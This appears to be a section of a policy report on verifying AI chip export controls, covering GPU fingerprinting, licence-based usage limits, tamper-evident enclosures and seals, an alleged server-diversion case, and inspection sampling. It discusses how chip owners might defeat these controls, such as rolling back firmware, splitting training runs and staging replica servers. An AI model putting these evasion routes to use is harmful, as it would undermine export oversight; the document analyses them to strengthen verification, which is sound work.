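Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs that the program could confuse, while a fleet of 100,000 forms about 5 billion. If one pair in a million were too similar to tell apart, a test of 24 GPUs would have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of including such a pair. The fleet would contain around 5,000 of them, so the program could mistake roughly one chip in ten for another.

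The interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent comes from repeated runs on the same 24 GPUs, so it doesn't show whether a twenty-fifth GPU would resemble one of them. More runs would only narrow the interval. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the function needs testing on more GPUs and seeds, and they expect a larger fleet to require more fingerprints per chip.

The experiment was also easier than a location check would be. Every fingerprint came from one of the 24 GPUs on record, and the researchers only had to choose the closest match. In a location check, the reply might come from an unknown chip or from no chip at all, and choosing the closest match would still name a GPU on record. A verifier would therefore need a pass mark for how close the match must be. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict pass mark would reject some genuine chips and a loose one could accept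 impostors. An evaluator would have to measure both error rates at the same pass mark.

Registration would also take the factory almost 12 hours per chip, assuming one fresh seed a day for five years (1,825 seeds) and eight runs per seed, as in the experiment. That might be acceptable, but the records would be very sensitive, because anyone who stole them could look up the answer to each challenge without the chip. The proposal therefore replaces a secret inside each chip with a large collection of secrets at the manufacturer, which an evaluator would have to examine as carefully as the signing systems.

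### A slow fingerprint leaves room to move

Variation in the running time is a more immediate problem. If a run normally takes 2.9 seconds but varies by 1 per cent, the verifier has to allow for an extra 29 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that gives the owner about 2,900 km of slack, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Keeping the slack below 100 km would require a running time that is predictable to within one millisecond, or about 0.03 per cent.

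Tee and Happel warn that even a perfectly consistent running time wouldn't be enough, because an owner might find a way to run the program faster than the verifier expects. A 7 per cent speed-up would save about 200 milliseconds, in principle enough for a signal to travel to the far side of the world and back. The evaluator therefore needs to know the shortest possible running time, which can't be determined from the average of 480 ordinary runs.

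The timed reply itself has to depend on the chip's physical differences. If the test timed a quick signed reply and used the slow fingerprint only to identify the chip, a copied key in Kuala Lumpur could give the quick reply while the real chip in Shanghai produced the fingerprint. A fingerprinting program that finished in 10 milliseconds with the same 1 per cent variation would add only 10 km of slack, but the shorter run would collect less information about the chip and might identify it less reliably.

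Nobody attacked the fingerprint in this experiment, and the researchers hadn't yet shown that it survives transport, restarts, changes in temperature or years of use. Tee and Happel say that establishing its security would probably take several rounds of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the function and its designers then improve it. The attackers would try to run the program faster, or to model a chip well enough to reproduce its answers without using it. Knowledge of the GPU's internal design would help a great deal, so the manufacturer would ideally take part.

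They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones would still worry about being caught by a new one. This would help only if the functions had different weaknesses. The manufacturer would also have to run the reserve functions on every chip before sale, or there would be no original results to compare later ones with.

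### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay tried a related idea in June 2026. Their program measures how long each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of memory, and uses the resulting map as the chip's fingerprint. It combines a summary of the map with network timing evidence in a small file called a topology certificate, which others can check without a GPU. The program needs no vendor key and no special access to the machine, so it could work on GPUs that don't support attestation.

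The map was stable over six hours of heavy use on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The measured delays typically varied by only 0.025 per cent. Tee and Happel didn't run a comparable test.

The identity test was much weaker. Alpay and Alpay told one RTX 5090 from one RTX PRO 6000 with 100 per cent accuracy, but these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units respectively, so they should be distinguishable. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier work by others for the claim that such methods can separate two GPUs of the same model. A smuggler with 5,000 chips of the same model would have many close substitutes for any one of them, so Tee and Happel's work on 24 H200s is better evidence on this point.

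The certificate is more convincing as a check on the type of chip. The V100, H200 and B200 had clearly different memory layouts, so a provider who rented out an old GPU under a newer one's name would probably fail the check. The check could also help expose a cheap GPU used in place of an expensive one that has gone to China.

Alpay and Alpay also argue that the fingerprint prevents relaying, in which a machine forwards its challenge to another machine in an approved place and returns that machine's prompt reply. They reason that the second machine can't reproduce the first one's map. But in their B200 test, the GPU didn't produce the timed replies. Their certificate contains both the map and the timing results, which shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that the same machine produced them. And because the map hardly changes, an owner who controls the host might be able to record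 it once and submit the recording later.

The researchers don't call the certificate tamper-proof, and they consider confidential-computing attestation stronger on GPUs that support it. For now, both kinds of fingerprint look more useful for in-person inspections than for checks by a distant landmark server. An inspector beside the rack could run the program and compare the result with the factory's record, and a three-second wait wouldn't matter.

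## Can a usage limit be removed or switched off?

A usage limit has to keep working for years while the owner has the chip, even when nobody outside is checking. An owner who removes it has an unrestricted chip and may never need to respond to a remote server. Most of the limits that researchers have proposed for AI chips have not been built, so an evaluator has to rely on design documents, one small prototype and the history of similar limits on other products. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require limits that hinder a chip, but an exporter could still offer them or a treaty could call for them.

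### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could install through a firmware update. A regulator signs each numbered licence, which names one chip and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

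1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with the right chip ID, a valid signature and a higher number than any licence already used.

2. If it finds none, the chip refuses to compute.

3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence's number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.

4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until the firmware finds another licence.

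Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, but its public documentation doesn't show how much protected memory is free. If each used licence permanently takes up one bit and only 100 bits are free, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the limit into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data within the chip. Each block would generate a random number, accept only a licence made for that number, and stop its part of the chip when the licence's allowance ran out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Ten thousand blocks would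 take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. They would store no secret keys for an attacker to extract, but Ansari points out that they would be exposed all over the chip, with no single boundary to protect.

Chip firms already sell operating licences. O'Gara and colleagues describe Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain features of Intel chips.

### Counting computation

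Clock cycles show how long a chip has run, but not how much arithmetic went into a particular model. A regulator who wanted to cap the size of training runs would need to count the operations on every chip involved.

Current chips count many of their own operations. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a usage control but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, users can reset the counters. A secure meter would prevent this, but Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes.

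Adding up the counts is also difficult, because the same work can be counted twice when chips exchange results. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a verifiable "receipt" to each intermediate result. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the receipt list each contributing chip separately to prevent double counting. They estimate that a list of a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data AI chips normally exchange.

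### Limits on speed and connections

Some limits would slow a chip or restrict its connections without stopping it. NVIDIA has already sold chips with the simplest kind, a fixed speed limit. Its A800, a version of the A100 made for China in 2022, could exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit the size of a cluster. With a fixed set, the manufacturer groups chips so that they can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. With an adjustable cap, chips check one another's cryptographic identities and connect only up to a permitted number, and a regulator could change that number. A fixed set is simpler, but it is not yet known how to replace a broken chip without letting the owner add others.

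The only working prototype among the new designs controls individual jobs on a small reconfigurable chip. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) places a gate between the processor that submits work and the circuit that performs it. A separate authority seals each approved job with a number. The gate checks the whole job, marks the approval as used, and only then starts the work. In tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 jobs whose contents had been changed or whose approval had already been used. It delayed each start by about ten microseconds. The study did not cover physical attacks, so its results provide little evidence about whether the gate would stop an owner with a laboratory.

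| Limit | What enforces it | What it has to protect | After losing contact | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | The chip's firmware | Firmware version, last licence number, allowance | Halts when its stored licences run out | On paper |
| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits in the chip | Random numbers, allowances, the regulator's public key | Halts when its allowance runs out | On paper |
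| Cap on computation | Secure meters and a processor that checks them | Counts and receipts | Could continue up to the cap | On paper |
| Fixed set of chips | A root of trust in the group | List of permitted chips | Could keep working within the set | On paper |
| Adjustable cluster cap | Chips or network equipment | Chip identities, current cap | Would probably keep its last cap | On paper |
| Approval of each job | A gate in front of the processor doing the work | Secret key, last job number | Starts no newly submitted jobs | Small prototype |

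### Restoring old firmware or resetting a count

An owner who can't alter the firmware may still be able to install an older, genuine version without the limit. The usual protection is for the chip to reject any version below a minimum number, which can't be lowered once raised. Petrie recommends using attestation to confirm that each chip's minimum has increased, since downloading an update doesn't prove this. An evaluator should try to install every earlier release that the manufacturer has signed, including internal test versions.

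Newer firmware can also have a flaw, and a chip that is never updated to fix it remains vulnerable. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence specify the oldest firmware it will work with, so an owner who refuses an update eventually runs out of licences. If licences last three months, the owner can delay a repair by that long. CNAS proposes a security module that would block any chip without current firmware. The possible delay would then depend on how often the module receives information about which firmware is current.

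Resetting a chip affects its usage limit differently depending on the design. In Petrie's security blocks, the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so an owner who resets the chip loses any unused allowance. In El-Hadedy's gate, a reset clears the secret key and the record of used approvals. The security results therefore assume that untrusted software can't reset the gate or load a different key, but a regulator can't assume the same of an owner who controls the power supply.

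The timing of a power cut matters too. O'Gara and colleagues discuss saving a fast-moving counter to permanent memory once an hour, with a small energy reserve to save the latest value if the power fails. If that last save failed, each power cut could erase almost an hour of recorded work. The evaluator should cut the power at many moments, including during a save, and check that the count never falls.

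A licence measured in clock cycles doesn't run down while a chip is being shipped. In Petrie's firmware design, unplugging the chip erases the rest of its current licence, but unused licences in memory would still work when the chip arrived. The regulator could ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more, or add an expiry date. An expiry date requires a trustworthy clock, so the evaluator would also have to check that the owner can't stop the clock or set it back.

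### Splitting the work

Even when nobody can tamper with a limit, an owner may be able to get around it by splitting a large job into pieces that each stay below it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists this as a remaining risk for caps on computation. Licences that count each chip's cycles are less vulnerable, because every piece still counts against a chip's licence.

A chip owner could split a training run by stopping at the cap, saving the model, and starting a supposedly new run from the saved copy. Petrie and Aarne would discourage this by delaying any data that enters the cluster from outside, unless an auditor has checked where it came from. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. The owner could also run the pieces at the same time in separate clusters. Those clusters would need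 to exchange results much more often, so a delay of a few seconds might slow them meaningfully.

Limits on cluster size are also vulnerable because, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, a few compromised devices could act as bridges between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Suppose an owner has 40 clusters of 256 chips, and removing the limit from one chip costs $50,000. Removing it from all 10,240 chips would cost about $512 million, but altering one chip per cluster to act as a bridge would cost only $2 million. An evaluator who multiplied the cost per chip by the number of chips would therefore greatly overestimate the cost of defeating the limit.

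The evaluator should measure how much slower a realistic training job runs when its owner splits it to stay within the limit. If the split job still runs at 80 per cent of its normal speed, the limit is mostly an inconvenience. The evaluator would have to repeat this test every year or so, because developers keep improving their methods for training across distant sites.

Evidence from outside the chips might help expose a split. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. An inspector could later ask the operator to account for any of it. This is also a paper design. It wouldn't limit anything, but it would make it harder for a data centre to secretly exchange results with another site.

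### Failing open and failing closed

Licences are deliberately designed to fail closed, meaning that a fault stops the chip, rather than fail open, which would leave it usable. Petrie explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place and has no internet connection. The chip therefore has to stop unless it keeps receiving permission.

If chips need regular licence renewals, honest customers depend on the licensing office. Suppose licences last seven days, renewals are spread evenly over the week, and the office goes down for three days. If chips renew only when their licences expire, about 43 per cent of them will stop working. If they renew with half the time left, none will. But a stolen chip could keep working for up to a week on a seven-day licence, or for a month if it had stored several. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days and preparing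 other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

A limit that fails closed when it loses contact may fail open under another fault, so the evaluator should also test what happens when a licence is corrupt, when two meters disagree, or when someone opens the case. Petrie's firmware design would discard the rest of the current licence if the meters disagreed. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets a much stricter standard, under which nobody could bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Meeting that standard would probably require a secure enclosure as well as a well-designed limit. A false alarm would then permanently disable a working device, and anyone who could trigger the response could use it against the owner.

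### Who can sign an update

An attacker may be able to remove a limit by subverting the process for changing it. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip checks the regulator's licences using a public key stored in firmware that the manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key with their own. This arrangement might be acceptable, but an evaluator should state that the manufacturer can overrule the regulator.

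By contrast, the security blocks' public key is part of the circuit, so no update can replace it, even after someone steals the regulator's matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft.

Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each update. If any three of five signatures were enough, a thief would need three keys, but losing three keys would make further updates impossible. They also suggest that small changes could require fewer signatures than large ones, and that an update could change who approves later updates. An evaluator should check whether these two features together would let an update classed as small add new signers who could then approve large changes.

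### Limits that have already met their users

The closest precedent from NVIDIA is a limit on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021 the company released the RTX 3060, a gaming GPU, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. About three weeks later, NVIDIA published a test driver that removed the limiter in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver and said it had accidentally included code for internal development.

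NVIDIA then revised the card and extended the limiter to other cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. By August 2021, mining software could run the cards at about 70 per cent of their full mining speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored essentially full speed without changing the hardware. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later, so the limit no longer had much purpose.

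The accidental release shows why evaluators should also test the manufacturer's internal versions. The later defeats suggest a different problem, that the limiter had to distinguish mining from other work while programmers had a strong incentive to disguise it. Controls that recognise AI training could have the same problem. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Petrie's licences would avoid the need to recognise training by counting all work alike.

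The Clipper chip is an older example of a control that had to withstand attacks by its own users. The US government announced it in April 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting authorised agencies listen in. Outside experts reviewed the secret encryption algorithm that summer and found no significant risk that someone could break it through a shortcut. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. He needed only a prototype device and an ordinary computer, and the attack took about 42 minutes on average.

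The weak point was a check value meant to stop users from disabling government access, which was only 16 bits long, and not the encryption algorithm. The National Security Agency replied that people who wanted to avoid access would probably choose simpler methods. That may have been true, but it did little to defend the control. The expert review had examined the algorithm, whereas the government mainly needed to know whether a user could get the benefits of the chip without allowing government access. An evaluator of a usage limit should likewise test whether an owner can get unlimited computing, however good the cryptography is. Clipper never became widely used, which O'Gara and colleagues attribute to privacy concerns as well as technical weaknesses.

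Game consoles are useful evidence because their makers expect some owners to attack them and millions of people have one at home. Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, and nobody published a break until 2010. That December, a group called fail0verflow showed that a mistake in how Sony produced its digital signatures let outsiders work out signing keys. People could then sign their own software for consoles they had never touched. Sony issued new firmware and sued several people involved. A test of the console alone could have missed the mistake, so an evaluator should also examine the signatures a manufacturer produces.

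Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013, lasted much longer. Its designers assumed that the attacker would own the console and have it in hand, as Microsoft's Tony Chen explained in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. For more than a decade, nobody published a complete defeat of its start-up checks. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen reportedly achieved one by inducing a fault in the chip, which requires physical access. Firmware updates can't rewrite start-up code that is permanently in the silicon, so this kind of flaw remains in every console already sold.

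The Xbox One's security lasted twelve years, longer than most AI chips stay in service, which is encouraging for people who want to build usage limits. However, strong security may not be the only reason. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode for a small fee, which removed one motive for attacking the rest of the console. Fail0verflow argued that Sony had created such a motive in 2010, when it stopped letting PlayStation 3 owners install Linux. The owner of a restricted AI chip might have far more to gain from an attack than any console owner, and might have no legal alternative.

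### Why four failures are not a failure rate

All four of these controls eventually failed, but that doesn't mean all such controls do. A researcher who breaks a famous product can give a talk about it, while a limit that nobody defeats rarely gets attention. If companies deployed 100 limits and 20 failed publicly while 80 held, someone who studied only the published cases would find a failure rate of 100 per cent.

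Other omissions make controls look stronger than they are. A smuggler who found a way to remove a limit from AI chips would have good reason to keep it secret. Some limits may also survive because nobody has tried hard to remove them. Intel On Demand has no well-known break, but that could be because it is hard to break or because it is an unattractive target.

A fairer estimate would start with a list of every comparable limit released in a given period, compiled before anyone checked which had been defeated. Researchers would then record how long each limit lasted, how much an attacker could gain, and how many people had access to the device. Until someone does this, the historical cases are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how long a limit on AI chips would last.

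## Can enclosures, seals and inspections reveal tampering?

An owner who can't remove a usage limit with software may try opening the server instead. Defences range from a tamper-evident seal, such as a numbered sticker across the lid, to an enclosure that detects an intrusion and sets off an alarm. A tamper-responsive enclosure also takes protective action, usually by erasing the chip's secret keys.

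A tamper alarm is useless if only the owner hears it, but erasing the keys works even when nobody else is on site. None of these defences helps if a server is missing or fake, so a regulator also needs inspections, and owners can deceive inspectors in other ways.

### How the FlexHEG enclosure would work

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposed design in which a small security processor checks how an AI chip is used and an enclosure protects them both. Petrie and Aarne describe several versions of the enclosure. A typical one would work as follows:

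1. A thin conductor runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds).

2. Cutting or drilling through the wall changes the measurement. Other sensors look for lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature.

3. Any of several independent sensors can trigger the response, so an attacker can't succeed by defeating just one. The response might erase the keys or permanently damage the chip.

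4. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner unplugs the server.

A second version would use no battery. The chip would calculate its key from the electrical properties of the wall itself, so damaging the wall would destroy the key. However, the calculation might take seconds, while active sensors can react in milliseconds. Losing the key would stop the chip from computing only if the chip needed the key for something essential, such as decrypting its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could then get every disabled chip working again.

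The enclosure was at an early stage when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They listed a tamper-evident version as the first of four projects for future work. The FlexHEG prototype they mention measures a chip's power use to monitor its workload, not to detect intrusion. They also cite a prototype that detects intrusion by measuring radio waves inside a case, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures now sold for other devices.

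Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the design into their chips, protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development. Adding an enclosure to finished servers would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added parts from the chip, or to divert some chips before anyone adds the parts.

### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

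An enclosure has to let out the AI chip's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. An evaluator would have to attack these openings as well as the solid wall, with the chip running at full power.

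Cables create a similar problem. AI chips constantly exchange data with one another, and an attacker could tap a cable outside the enclosure without touching the mesh. The chips would therefore have to encrypt what they send. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

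Repairs favour small enclosures. A technician who opens one to replace a chip does much the same thing as an attacker, so the designers would prefer never to reopen it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, and if failures are independent, the chance that an enclosure contains at least one failed chip is:

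| Chips in the enclosure | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 8 (a typical server) | 4% | 17% |
| 72 (a large rack) | 28% | 80% |

These figures leave out failed cables, pumps and power supplies. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a large enclosure can stay closed after a few chips fail. This is easier in a rack where all chips connect through central switches than in a grid, where a broken chip interrupts the path between its neighbours.

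The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Suppose 100,000 chips are in enclosures of eight, and each enclosure has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year. There would be 12 or 13 false alarms a year. If an alarm only calls an inspector, the regulator can easily handle that many. If it destroys the chips, honest owners lose about 100 chips a year, and far more if a heatwave or a faulty batch of sensors sets off many alarms together.

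### What happened when researchers tested seals

Seals avoid most of these problems. Petrie and Aarne think data centres could fairly easily adopt the seals and continuous video used in nuclear monitoring. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without getting caught.

The best-known evidence on seals comes from Roger Johnston, who led vulnerability assessment teams at the US national laboratories Los Alamos and, later, Argonne. He counts a seal as defeated only if an attacker opens it and then closes or replaces it without detection. His teams assessed 244 kinds of mechanical and electronic seals from government and commercial sources, and found a way to defeat each one.

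| Johnston's results for 244 kinds of seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one person to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |

At the mean defeat time, one person could defeat the seals on 10,000 servers in about 233 hours, or six working weeks. An outsider could hardly spend that long at the racks without someone noticing, but an owner could. Petrie and Aarne's argument therefore depends heavily on the cameras and who controls them.

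The figures are for practised attackers, and the seals were not a random sample of those on the market. The results are still discouraging, because about a fifth of the seals had some role in nuclear safeguards and the more sophisticated seals were not reliably better. Johnston also found that most of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often training inspectors to look for signs of a particular attack. An evaluator should therefore test a seal with the people who will inspect it, and give them only the time they will have in practice.

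Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret and erase it when someone opens them. To hide the tampering, an attacker would have to recreate the erased secret, whereas with an ordinary seal the attacker tries to hide the mark that opening it leaves. The key-erasing enclosure uses the same principle.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) records the unique pattern of scratches inside the cap of each traditional metal seal before using it. Inspectors later remove the seal and send it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the pattern with the record. This makes a counterfeit much harder to pass off, but the result comes days or weeks after the visit. Inspectors can check newer electronic and fibre-optic seals on the spot.

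Before the IAEA approves security-critical equipment for routine use, specialists from outside the development team try to defeat it, and the agency also tests it under conditions such as heat and radiation. The detailed findings are usually confidential. A regulator for AI chips could copy this process, but a seal approved for a nuclear store might not work on a server that technicians open every few months.

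The agency also uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material between visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe adding a laser curtain, whose scanners detect movement around guarded objects, so that an attacker would have to deceive both the scanners and the cameras.

Even good equipment covers only the places where inspectors install it. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began considering a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, the equivalent would be comparing inspection results with sales records, electricity use and intelligence about undeclared data centres.

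### The Super Micro case

In the Super Micro case, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had many of the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

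Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer that August. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers at the places where the buyer claimed to keep its servers. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that one company auditor allegedly missed an inspection he should have attended while the buyer paid for his entertainment elsewhere.

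In December, the defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker prepared them with copied labels and serial numbers, using no tool more specialised than a household appliance. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, but such footage helps inspectors only if they see it in time.

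Most of these claims have not been tested in court. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third defendant is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

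If the allegations are true, identification by appearance and serial number failed. The deception required a rented warehouse, replicas and a few people willing to lie, and it probably cost a tiny fraction of what the servers were worth.

### Switching on a sample

A replica can carry a real serial number but can't produce the signature of the GPU that belongs with it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming that equipment works, and suggest serial-number checks as a first screen with attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation. An inspection on those lines might have four steps:

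1. The inspector gets a list of the servers that should be at the site, with the identity of each GPU inside, from the manufacturer. The inspector draws a random sample and doesn't show it to the owner in advance.

2. At the site, the inspector finds the chosen servers and watches staff switch them on.

3. The inspector cuts the servers off from every outside network, connects a trusted computer and sends each GPU a fresh challenge. Without this isolation, a server in Malaysia could forward the challenge to the real GPU in China.

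4. The inspector compares the signed replies with the manufacturer's records. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA already supports attestation checks without an internet connection.

A server that won't start has not passed. One may just be broken, but ten in a sample of 59 would be very suspicious, and the inspector could take a few away for examination. If a warehouse lacks the power and cooling to run AI servers, the inspector could have the sample moved under supervision to a data centre that has them.

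If someone had extracted a GPU's key, a replica containing a cheap computer could use it to produce valid signatures. An inspector could guard against this by also giving each server a large calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time. Neither the signature nor the calculation would show that an owner had physically altered a real chip to remove a usage limit, so the inspector would still have to examine the chip's enclosure or seal.

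The manufacturer's list may be the hardest part to get. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Commerce Department's records show how many chips it has licensed for export to a buyer over time, not which ones are at a site now. General record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres in one special authorisation programme must keep them and report twice a year. Without a list, an inspector can test only the servers that the owner presents, so the owner could hide others.

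### Cameras and return requests

Inspectors can't visit every site often, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider remote inspections. The effectiveness ratings in the table are their judgements, not test results.

| Method | How an owner might deceive it | Safeguards | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Replicas, copied labels, impostors | Names of staff in advance; attestation of a random sample | High |
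| Fixed cameras | Recorded or AI-generated video | Cameras that sign their footage; each camera in view of another | Medium |
| Video walkthrough, with staff carrying the camera | The same, or a tour of only the convincing racks | Unpredictable instructions; showing a code that the auditor has just supplied | Medium |
| Return request for a particular chip | A different chip or a replica with the right number | Short deadline; attestation on arrival | High |

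Live video of a rack doesn't show that its servers work, so it is more useful if the auditor also asks for attestation during the session. A signed reply alone doesn't show which rack it came from. To link the replies to the rack, staff could disconnect a chosen server during the walkthrough while the auditor checks that its GPUs, and no others, stop responding.

An inspector doesn't have to travel if owners are asked to send chips back, and data centres already have procedures for removing broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Their deadline of 24 to 48 hours might still give a prepared smuggler time to bring one chip back, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about half a day at most. Asking for 20 chips at once would make that much harder, and an established courier's records could show where the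 owner handed over each package.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a share d of the fleet has been diverted, and an inspection catches a diverted chip with probability c when that chip is in the sample. One random check finds a diverted chip with probability c × d and misses with probability 1 − cd. If the fleet is large and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks find at least one is:

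probability of detection = 1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one diverted chip, (1 − cd)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less. If 5 per cent of the fleet has been diverted and every check is perfect, the inspector needs 59 checks. If each check catches a diverted chip only half the time, the inspector needs 119. The table gives the number of checks for other cases.

| Share of fleet diverted | Every diverted chip in the sample caught | Half caught | One in ten caught | None caught |
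|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 149 | No number is enough |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No number is enough |

Once a fleet is much larger than the sample, its size hardly matters, so 59 good checks are as informative about 100,000 chips as about 10,000. This makes inspections affordable. If half of the 2,107 servers in the August audit had been replicas, switching on five at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

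However, the sample has to be random. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so checking all eight GPUs in one server gives little more information than checking one. An inspector who examined 59 GPUs in eight neighbouring servers would have made only about eight independent checks, with a 34 per cent chance of finding a 5 per cent diversion. If the checks were spread over several months, the owner could also move the same real servers from site to site ahead of the inspector.

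### Why an untested seal breaks the calculation

Calling a seal "tamper-evident" doesn't establish how often inspectors will recognise that it has been defeated. If 5 per cent of servers have secretly altered chips and an inspector who relies on their seals recognises every defeated one, 59 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server. If the inspector recognises only one defeated seal in ten, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A report of no tampering wouldn't show which detection rate applied.

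Even a detection rate measured in tests can be misleading if it averages over different attacks. Suppose half of all smugglers use an attack that the inspector never detects, and the other half use one that the inspector always detects. The average detection rate is 50 per cent, so the formula gives 119 checks. But every check fails against the first group, so the overall chance of detection can't exceed 50 per cent, even if the inspector examines the whole fleet. The inspector can raise that limit by adding a different kind of check that the same attack wouldn't defeat, such as attestation or an X-ray of a few enclosures.

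To measure c, an evaluator could have a skilled team defeat some seals, mix them with untouched ones, and give them all to ordinary inspectors who don't know how many have been defeated. If the inspectors recognised 10 of 20 defeated seals, the best estimate of c would be 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about 27 to 73 per cent. Across that range, an inspector looking for a 5 per cent violation would need about 80 to 220 checks.

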